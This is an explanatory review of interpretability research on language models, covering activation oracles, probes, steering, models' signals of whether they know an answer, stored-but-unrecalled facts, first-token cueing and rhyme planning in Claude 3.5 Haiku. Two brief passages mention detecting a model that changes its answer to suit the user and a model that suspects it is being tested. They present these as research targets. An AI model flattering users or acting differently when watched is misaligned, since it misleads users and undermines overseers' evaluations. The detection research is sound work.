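Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on models' ordinary reasoning. They found that 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic, and others were specific but wrong. When a model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When a model was about to answer a sum, the oracle repeatedly gave 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8369.

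An oracle's correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may reconstruct the nearby words from the activations and answer from those, which is called text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this with pairs of problems, one complete and one missing key information. They took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problem and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete one. The model's state should have differed between the two problems, but in 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing.

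The reader may also answer correctly from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared Patchscopes and a trained reader, a forerunner of activation oracles, with a text-only baseline on facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the trained reader were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time.

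They then taught a model facts about invented people, including their favourite foods, and neither reader recovered any of these facts. When they taught such facts to the readers but not the model under study, the trained reader still named the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although a faithful reader should have found nothing.

Some information still seems to get through. In a similar test with invented people but real foods and sports, Karvonen and colleagues got about 14% accuracy from oracles for three open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracles had never seen these facts, so the extra correct answers probably came from the activations.

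Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on questions about a model's upcoming reasoning, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far. The new oracles' answers were less vague but still often made up. Asking the same question repeatedly can help identify reliable answers. In one version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy was 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that condition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation well enough for a second network to rebuild it, also contain made-up details.

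### Making the model answer early

In forced answering, researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway through, add a prompt that requires a final answer, and see what the model writes. This needs no access to activations. Boppana and colleagues also converted the model's scores for options A to D into probabilities. Without access to the scores, a researcher could estimate these probabilities by repeating the request many times and counting how often each answer appears.

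Forcing a model to answer early shows what it would answer if it had to stop there, which may differ from what it had already worked out. Producing the answer takes a few more runs of the network, and the model may finish the problem during those runs, using everything it has computed so far. The demand for an answer is also new text that changes the model's state, whereas a probe leaves the original run undisturbed. The advantage of forced answering is that it needs no separate reader, which might contribute knowledge of its own.

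### Changing the state

Steering along a probe's direction w turns an activation x into

x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets the direction. In the two-dimensional example, steering (1.5, 0.5) with α = −1 gives (−0.5, 0.5), and the cosine with w falls from 0.95 to −0.71. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applies this change at one layer for every token after the prompt, with α ranging from −20 to 20, and measures how often the final answer flips.

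A hard enough push in any direction can wreck a model's reasoning. A model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions will flip about half its answers, so a flip rate of 50% means little by itself. The researchers therefore also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Only flips beyond the number caused by these random pushes are evidence that the probe's direction matters.

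Patching doesn't require a direction, and it is less likely to create an unnatural state because it uses an activation the model produced. But it transfers everything in that activation, so patching from "Madison Square Garden is located in" may transfer the sentence's topic and grammar as well as the city.

### What each reader can and cannot find

| Reader | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
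|---|---|---|---|
| Single-position probe | One activation | A score for one chosen fact | Misses everything else, and may track something that merely goes along with the fact |
| Attention probe | Activations from many positions | A score for one chosen fact | May pick up an answer already in the text |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | One activation | Scores for the next token | May miss information that is not about the next token |
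| Future Lens | One activation | The next few tokens | May complete a common phrase |
| Patchscopes, activation oracles | One or more activations and a prompt | Words or sentences | May invent details, or answer from nearby text or its own knowledge |
| Forced answering | The text so far | An answer | May work the answer out on the spot |

Methods that can give freer answers about a model's internal state may also add more that doesn't come from the model. A probe trained to tell "yes" from "no" can't reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Detecting that takes another probe, and someone has to think of the possibility and collect examples of it first. An oracle, which answers in free text, might report the suspicion without being asked about it, but it might also report a suspicion the model doesn't have.

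When researchers know what they are looking for, a probe is usually the safer choice. Jakkli and colleagues tried to detect when a model had changed its answer to suit the user. Their oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 at best, and a probe had 0.77, though they scored the probe on its own training examples, which inflates its score. Bauer and colleagues are more positive about oracles. On a similar task, the original oracle's stated answers were no better than chance because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes". Even so, oracles they trained further on a set of narrow tasks never did better than simple probes. Oracles are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for, which researchers can then check with a probe.

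Failing to find information with any of these methods is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Han and colleagues warn that a probe's failure to train doesn't show that the information is absent. The logit lens often recovered only the token the model had just read from BLOOM's activations, but the tuned lens recovered much better predictions from the same activations.

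## Can a model's state show whether it knows an answer before it answers?

People can feel that they know an answer even when they can't recall it. The closest counterpart in a language model would be a signal that predicts, after the model has read a question but before it has written anything, whether its answer will be right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without first proposing an answer. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task. Their estimates also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for solving a maths problem, as expected if the estimates reflect the information available to the model at the time. On new tasks, though, the estimates were poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated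 model correctly answers about 70% of the questions it rates at 70%. Poorly calibrated estimates may still rank questions well, and AUROC measures only this ranking.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used probes on the last token of a query. They labelled queries by whether they were in the model's training data and by how much the model hallucinated (made up something plausible) in its response. A model can hallucinate even when the query was in its training data, because it may not have stored the right answer.

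### Reading the signal before the first word

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single direction in a model's activations separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they saved the activation at the last token, then let the model answer and graded the answer. They built a difference-of-means probe from the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, with zero halfway between the two means, so a positive score predicts a right answer.

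On 10,000 trivia questions, the probe did poorly in early layers, improved until about the middle of the network, and then levelled off. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Training the probe on 160 questions gave robust results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full training set of 48,540.

A probe that works on trivia may still rely on quirks of trivia questions, so the researchers tested the same probe on five other kinds of question without retraining it. They compared it with a text-only baseline, which learned from the same trivia questions but saw only a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

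| Questions | Probe | Text-only baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training topic) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Single sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-only baseline was slightly better than the probe on trivia but got much worse when the topic changed. The probe therefore seems to detect something that a summary of the question leaves out. However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success on single sums better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84).

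The probe was barely better than guessing on word problems. It did well on single sums, so numbers alone can't explain the failure. Probes trained on word problems did reasonably well on other word problems, so the activations do contain some information about whether the model will solve them, but that information doesn't lie along the direction that works for trivia.

One plausible reason is that a model either has a fact ready or doesn't, whereas its success on a word problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B more and more of its own written solution to a maths problem, each time asking whether it could solve the problem. Its answers moved from uncertain towards a firm yes or no. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, because the researchers compared the earlier answers with the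 model's last judgment, not with its actual success. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence estimates are consistently better calibrated after a model has solved a problem than before.

### Its own knowledge, or an easy question?

The probe's highest scores among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest scores for a wrong answer was for the writer A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. The probe might be detecting the model's confidence, or only that these people are famous. In people, too, the feeling of knowing an answer can come from familiarity with the subject.

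A signal that beats the text-only baseline could still be about the question rather than the model's knowledge, because the baseline uses a separate model's summary, which may not capture how famous someone is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, predicting one model's success from a different model's activations on the same question. If Llama's activations predict Gemma's mistakes as well as Gemma's own activations do, the signal is probably about the question.

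They compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, and also tried activations from a model built to summarise text. On the full sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's. Only Gemma's did reliably better than the best activations from another model, and only on factual questions.

But the three models tend to know the same things. On about 80% of the factual questions, any two of them were both right or both wrong. Signs that Llama knows an answer are therefore also good evidence that Gemma does, which could hide whatever is specific to Gemma. To remove this overlap, the researchers kept the probes as they were but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC from a model's own activations minus the best AUROC from outside activations,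 as a range over the three models:

| Questions | All questions | Only where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (three sets) | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | −0.006 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
| GSM1K, a set of school word problems | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

When the agreed questions were excluded, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but none in maths. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which is consistent with it coming from the model retrieving the fact. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, showed the advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

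The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, meaning 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. Working backwards from their figures, the probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance. The outside probes were also at a disadvantage, because where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, anything a probe detects about the outside model's own knowledge suggests the opposite of the truth about the other model. The result is still good evidence that models carry some signal specific to themselves, but it may exaggerate the signal's strength.

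In another test, they reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained probes on the model's activations for that text. These probes achieved 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on factual questions. This suggests that much of what the original probes detect is how familiar or difficult the topic is. Nelson and colleagues found much the same for students' feelings of knowing.

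### Being sure and being right

A signal that is specific to the model may also reflect how sure it is instead of whether it is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, separated the two with multiple-choice questions. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the correct option, and measured how concentrated its probabilities are by

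consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

The researchers trained ten open models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out of training. But the predictions often correlated more strongly with how consistently the model answered. When Qwen3.5 9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency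 and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option.

The result was the opposite for arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training ones, and models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency again when asked about science or medicine. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, and otherwise relies on how strongly it favours one answer. A probe halfway through the network could still read this second signal, so it isn't just a by-product of the output step.

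Koriat's deceptive questions had a similar effect on people. Such a probe can therefore detect when a model has no clear answer, but it is much less likely to detect a falsehood the model has learned well.

### Do models act on the signal?

Some models' internal states seem to show whether they know an answer before they give one. In *No Answer Needed*, a few models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt called for an answer in a set format. The questions that got this reply had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Javier Ferrando and others on small Gemma models, in which changing similar directions in the model's internal state affected whether it declined to answer.

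In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions far better than its responses did. The model received 3,369 questions, nearly a third of which had no definite answer because they were, for example, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 could tell the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, where guessing gives 50%. But the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions, slightly less than the 27% of answerable questions it declined. A probe for whether the model would correctly decline reached only 74.1%. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered even looked slightly more unanswerable in its activations than those it declined.

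This gap may not mean that the model fails to use information it has. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones did not, so the probe may have detected a difference in style. Giving an opinion on a hypothetical question is also not always a mistake. Nobody tested whether steering the model along the probe's direction makes it decline to answer more often.

Refusals are a poor test because developers train models to be helpful, and a model may answer despite a signal that it doesn't know. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a hard trial. In the Delegate Game, a model that has already taken a test sees the questions again. It can answer each one or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes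 an invented earlier round that shows how good the teammate is. A model that can tell what it knows should give the teammate the questions it got wrong in the test.

A model might also choose not to answer a question just because it looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic and length and, where possible, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in the test was at most 0.3. The correlation between choosing to answer and how concentrated the model's probabilities had been in the test reached nearly 0.5. As in the work of Yax and colleagues, the models seem to have had better access to how sure they were than to whether they were right.

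The models' choices often depended at least as much on how the question looked, and they sometimes used those cues wrongly. For example, several tended to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

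A model can score poorly in the game even if it has a good signal of whether it knows the answer. Some models hardly ever passed a question on, even to a teammate who had been right every time, and OpenAI's models were especially reluctant. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by passing on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Most of the difference between the two question types disappeared when the researchers measured whether models passed on the right questions. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may do better still.

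Knowing that one has an answer is also different from knowing what it is. People on the verge of recalling a word know that they know it but can't yet say it. To test the second ability, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. The models that did well on this test were often not the ones that did well at delegating.

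### What fine-tuning changes

Training can make models much better at reporting whether they know an answer, but measuring the improvement takes care. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a self-report that matched its performance 91% of the time. But it got 93% of the questions right, so it would have done better by always claiming to know. The researchers therefore used a measure that corrects for a general tendency to say yes:

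d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a model claims to know the answers it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it claims to know those it gets wrong. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts each rate to a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model's claims don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a d′ of 1 is moderate. The published figures imply that Gemini claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

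Five small open models started with a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64. To improve them, Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of each model, scored the copies on both kinds of question and moved the model towards the best ones. A copy earned one point for answering correctly and another for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. Without the point for correct answers, a model could score perfectly by getting everything wrong and always saying it didn't know. After training, d′ was between 0.89 and 1.02, about as high as for the best of the much larger commercial models.

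To check that the models weren't just recognising familiar trivia, the researchers taught them invented facts, then used only trivia to train them to report what they knew. The models also became better at telling which invented facts they knew. Familiarity from earlier training can't explain this, but the models may have been detecting how strongly they favoured one answer, which learning a new fact would also affect.

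Learning new facts after such training can undo some of the benefit. Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at judging whether they could answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Retraining the judgments raised the AUROC to 0.79 and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

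General damage from training could explain part of the drop, because ordinary training on new facts also made Qwen2.5 7B worse at questions it hadn't trained on. But a gentler method that avoided that damage still reduced the AUROC of the model's judgments from 0.69 to 0.60. The judgments seem to depend on learned cues that go out of date, because judgments based directly on stored facts should have changed when the model learned new ones. Fu and colleagues taught a model facts in three rounds. The AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when they trained the judgments only in the first round, but stayed at about 0.80 when they retrained them in every round.

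## Do models hold answers that they fail to produce?

When a language model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it (a recall failure). Both cases end in a wrong answer, so probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly can't distinguish them. To distinguish them, researchers have to look for the correct answer itself.

### Ranking the right answer first

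In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, an early attempt to find out, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had small open models answer each question 30 times, then used a probe trained to detect errors to choose among the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including cases where a model usually got a question wrong but occasionally got it right. The probes carried over poorly to tasks that needed different skills. They also chose only among answers the model had given, so they couldn't reveal an answer it never gave.

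Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, addressed this with a formal definition. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the candidate answers:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K works like an AUROC for a single question. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, so a K of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would write the answer or the probability that it would call the answer correct if asked. It can also come from a probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every output-based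 score.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
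| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight. The model would usually have written "BMW".

The researchers trained the probe on questions the model could answer. They paired each right answer with a wrong one the model gave when they made its output more random. If they had included many questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which wouldn't help it choose between candidate answers to the same question.

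The tests covered Gemma and two other models of similar size, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was higher than the best outward score's for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, so some of what a model fails to write can be recovered by asking it to judge a proposed answer.

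The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the sample, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer that did. The share fell to 7.2% under stricter conditions, one of which was that the probability of generating the correct answer had to be below 1%.

These cases show less than full knowledge of the answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, which means it rated the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Some right answers could also have ranked first by luck, especially when the model produced few different wrong answers. And the probe might use general cues about what a right answer looks like. Comparing it with a probe trained on a different model's activations would help rule this out. Ashuach and colleagues used this control for predictions of correctness.

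More fundamentally, ranking is a test of recognition and not of recall, because the researchers supply the correct answer.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model stores a fact and whether it can recall it. They used only what models write, so they could include commercial models whose activations are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

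In the storage test, a model either continued the Wikipedia passage from the point where the answer appears, or answered a question that replaced the passage's last sentence. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in most of eight attempts at either task, without any written reasoning. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the passage. Two were direct, asking where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To pass, the model had to be right most of the time on each question.

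GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures became more common. Larger models seem to store many more facts without getting correspondingly better at recalling them.

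The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. They don't explain all of it, since GPT-5 failed the direct questions alone for about 17% of the facts it had stored. The storage test may also be too generous. The researchers chose details that are hard to guess, but the passages averaged 116 words, and a passage that long could sometimes help a model guess a fact it hadn't stored.

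Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. The strongest models now seem to get obscure facts wrong more because they fail to retrieve them than because they never learned them. Researchers have usually blamed a failure to learn for models' frequent errors on such facts.

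Reversing a question also affects recall and recognition differently. Earlier research found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", which looked like a failure to learn the connection in both directions. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. But when models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models seem to have learned the connection in both directions but to have trouble using it in one. However, the wrong options may have been easier to rule out for reversed questions, which would weaken this evidence.

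If the problem is that models fail to recall answers, showing them the options should also narrow the gap between the answers probes can read and the answers models give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a comparatively small gap for factual knowledge, but a much larger one for reasoning and for questions about truthfulness and bias. On a test of social bias where "undetermined" is the right choice about half the time, Llama 3.1 8B chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, and probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Failed recall can't explain this difference, because the option was listed in the question. The paper suggests that models tend to give definite answers, so a model may also fail to produce an answer because something else in it favours another one.

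### Why thinking helps

Calderon and colleagues found that when reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts tested. With reasoning, models got right only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps them retrieve facts rather than work them out.

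It is less obvious why reasoning helps with a question like where Oasis first played, which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation, because the network runs again for each additional token, even if the words mean nothing. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered.

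The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but the right one after listing the kings in order. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had listed, with the answer removed. It answered correctly again, whereas meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

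Errors in the reasoning had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, the model was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Reasoning models don't necessarily use reasoning well for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they recall facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or code. Further training can also improve how they search their memory.

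### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but fails to produce it, a small hint might help it do so. Sok and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a method they call First-Token Cueing. A model first answers a question normally, taking its most likely token at each step. The researchers then ask again, but start the reply with the first token of the correct answer, which might be "Saint" if the answer is "Saint Petersburg". The model continues from there, and a separate model grades the result.

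They tested 16 open models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) on three sets of English questions. They excluded single-token answers from the main results because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. Among the others, larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The cue also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, though only 4% of them for Llama 3.1 70B.

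Models are also least certain at the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities was highest at the start of the answer and then fell sharply. Some of this drop is inevitable because the first token narrows the possible answers; few begin with "Saint", for example. But entropy at the first token also distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did, while entropy at the second and third tokens was much less informative. Across the 16 models, the first token's entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.83.

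Some wrong answers start with a token that could have begun the correct one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that nine models gave to possible first tokens. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given at least 20% of the probability to tokens that could begin the correct answer, and the share of such answers rose with model size. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model wrote one of those tokens but then continued with a wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

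Those cases are weak evidence that the model knew the answer, because the probability it gave "Adam" may have been for Adam Levine. In a smaller group, making up 3% to 10% of all errors, the model gave at least 20% probability to correct ways of starting the answer but produced an incorrect one. This can happen when the answer has several names. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave "Saint", "St" and "C" a combined probability of about 50%, but produced "Mos", which had 31%.

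### Does the cue give the answer away?

The obvious objection to First-Token Cueing is that the cue gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris after learning that it starts with "P". Tokens in these English answers average three to four characters, so the cue often reveals more than one letter.

In controls run by Sok and colleagues, a random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average, whereas the correct first token raised it by about 18 points. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's own likely choices, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. Starting the smaller Llama model's reply with "Given the question, my answer is:" had almost no effect.

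These results show that the cue has to be correct, and that just starting the reply for the model doesn't help. They don't answer the objection, because a correct cue should help and a misleading one should hurt even if the model doesn't already hold the answer.

The crossed-cue control tests the objection more directly. The researchers took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places or two people, and tried each question with both its own first token and its partner's, so that each token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They then compared pairs of first tokens to which the model had assigned similar probabilities, with neither more than about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

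When cued with the start of an answer, four models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If the cue only narrowed the possible answers, a model asked for an Olympic host city should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence. Wrong cues also changed the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer 74% of the time after the correct cue and 78% of the time after the wrong one.

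This is good evidence that the models have some information linking the question to its answer, but the effect is modest and has another possible explanation. A question about a French king and one about an American singer both have people as answers, and a model that has learned neither fact could still favor the correct start because it leads to a more fitting name. Matching the starts by probability should remove much of the influence of fit, since a model would already give an unfitting start a lower probability. A preference for the correct start also remained when the researchers matched narrower types of answer.

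In another check, the researchers had two Llama models attempt each question 16 times with written reasoning and no cue. The 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. With 16 attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but many of the corrected errors do seem to involve answers that the model can sometimes reach without the cue. The rest may include answers that the model never stored and guessed from the cue, so the share of errors that the cue corrects doesn't measure how many are recall failures.

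### How far the likeness to people goes

Sok and colleagues use tip-of-the-tongue states as a motivating analogy and don't propose a shared mechanism. Calderon and colleagues make the same comparison without claiming that models work as people do.

People and language models can both fail to produce an answer that is in their memory. Part of the word or some related facts can then help them produce it. Both can also recognise answers that they can't recall.

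The causes of the tip-of-the-tongue state in people and of these failures in models may have little in common. In the leading account, the human state comes from weak connections between a word and its sounds, and nobody has found a corresponding weakness in these models. People in this state also feel that the word is missing and often know its first letter, whereas the models in these experiments wrote a wrong answer and failed to produce the start of the right one. The models' uncertainty at the first token is not equivalent to that feeling, because a model that had never stored the answer could be just as uncertain.

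Models are also poor at finding the right first character themselves. People who have forgotten a name sometimes go through the alphabet, and Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B do something similar by starting its answer with each letter and digit in turn. For 64% of the questions, at least one of the 36 resulting answers was correct. But using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When its original answer began with the wrong character, the model was usually more confident continuing from the right character than from a typical alternative. It was more confident continuing from the right character than from its original wrong one in only 40% of these cases.

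## Do models choose words ahead of writing them?

A model usually answers a factual question straight away, so it has little time to hold the answer before writing it. In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line limits which words can end the second, but the model has to write several other words before it gets there. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" active at the line break of the carrot couplet. Researchers have since looked for similar plans in open models, and they disagree about how common these are, partly because they test for different things.

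### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "rabbit"

To trace how Haiku arrived at "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often represent a recognisable concept. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had led to it.

The word "it" at the end of the first line activated features for its sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the second line with that word.

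The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers tested this account by changing activations in Haiku itself. Haiku had originally written "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" had also depended on the "rabbit" features, which promoted other features that are active before comparisons. Changing the "rabbit" features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

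The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with the first, but both lead naturally to their last word.

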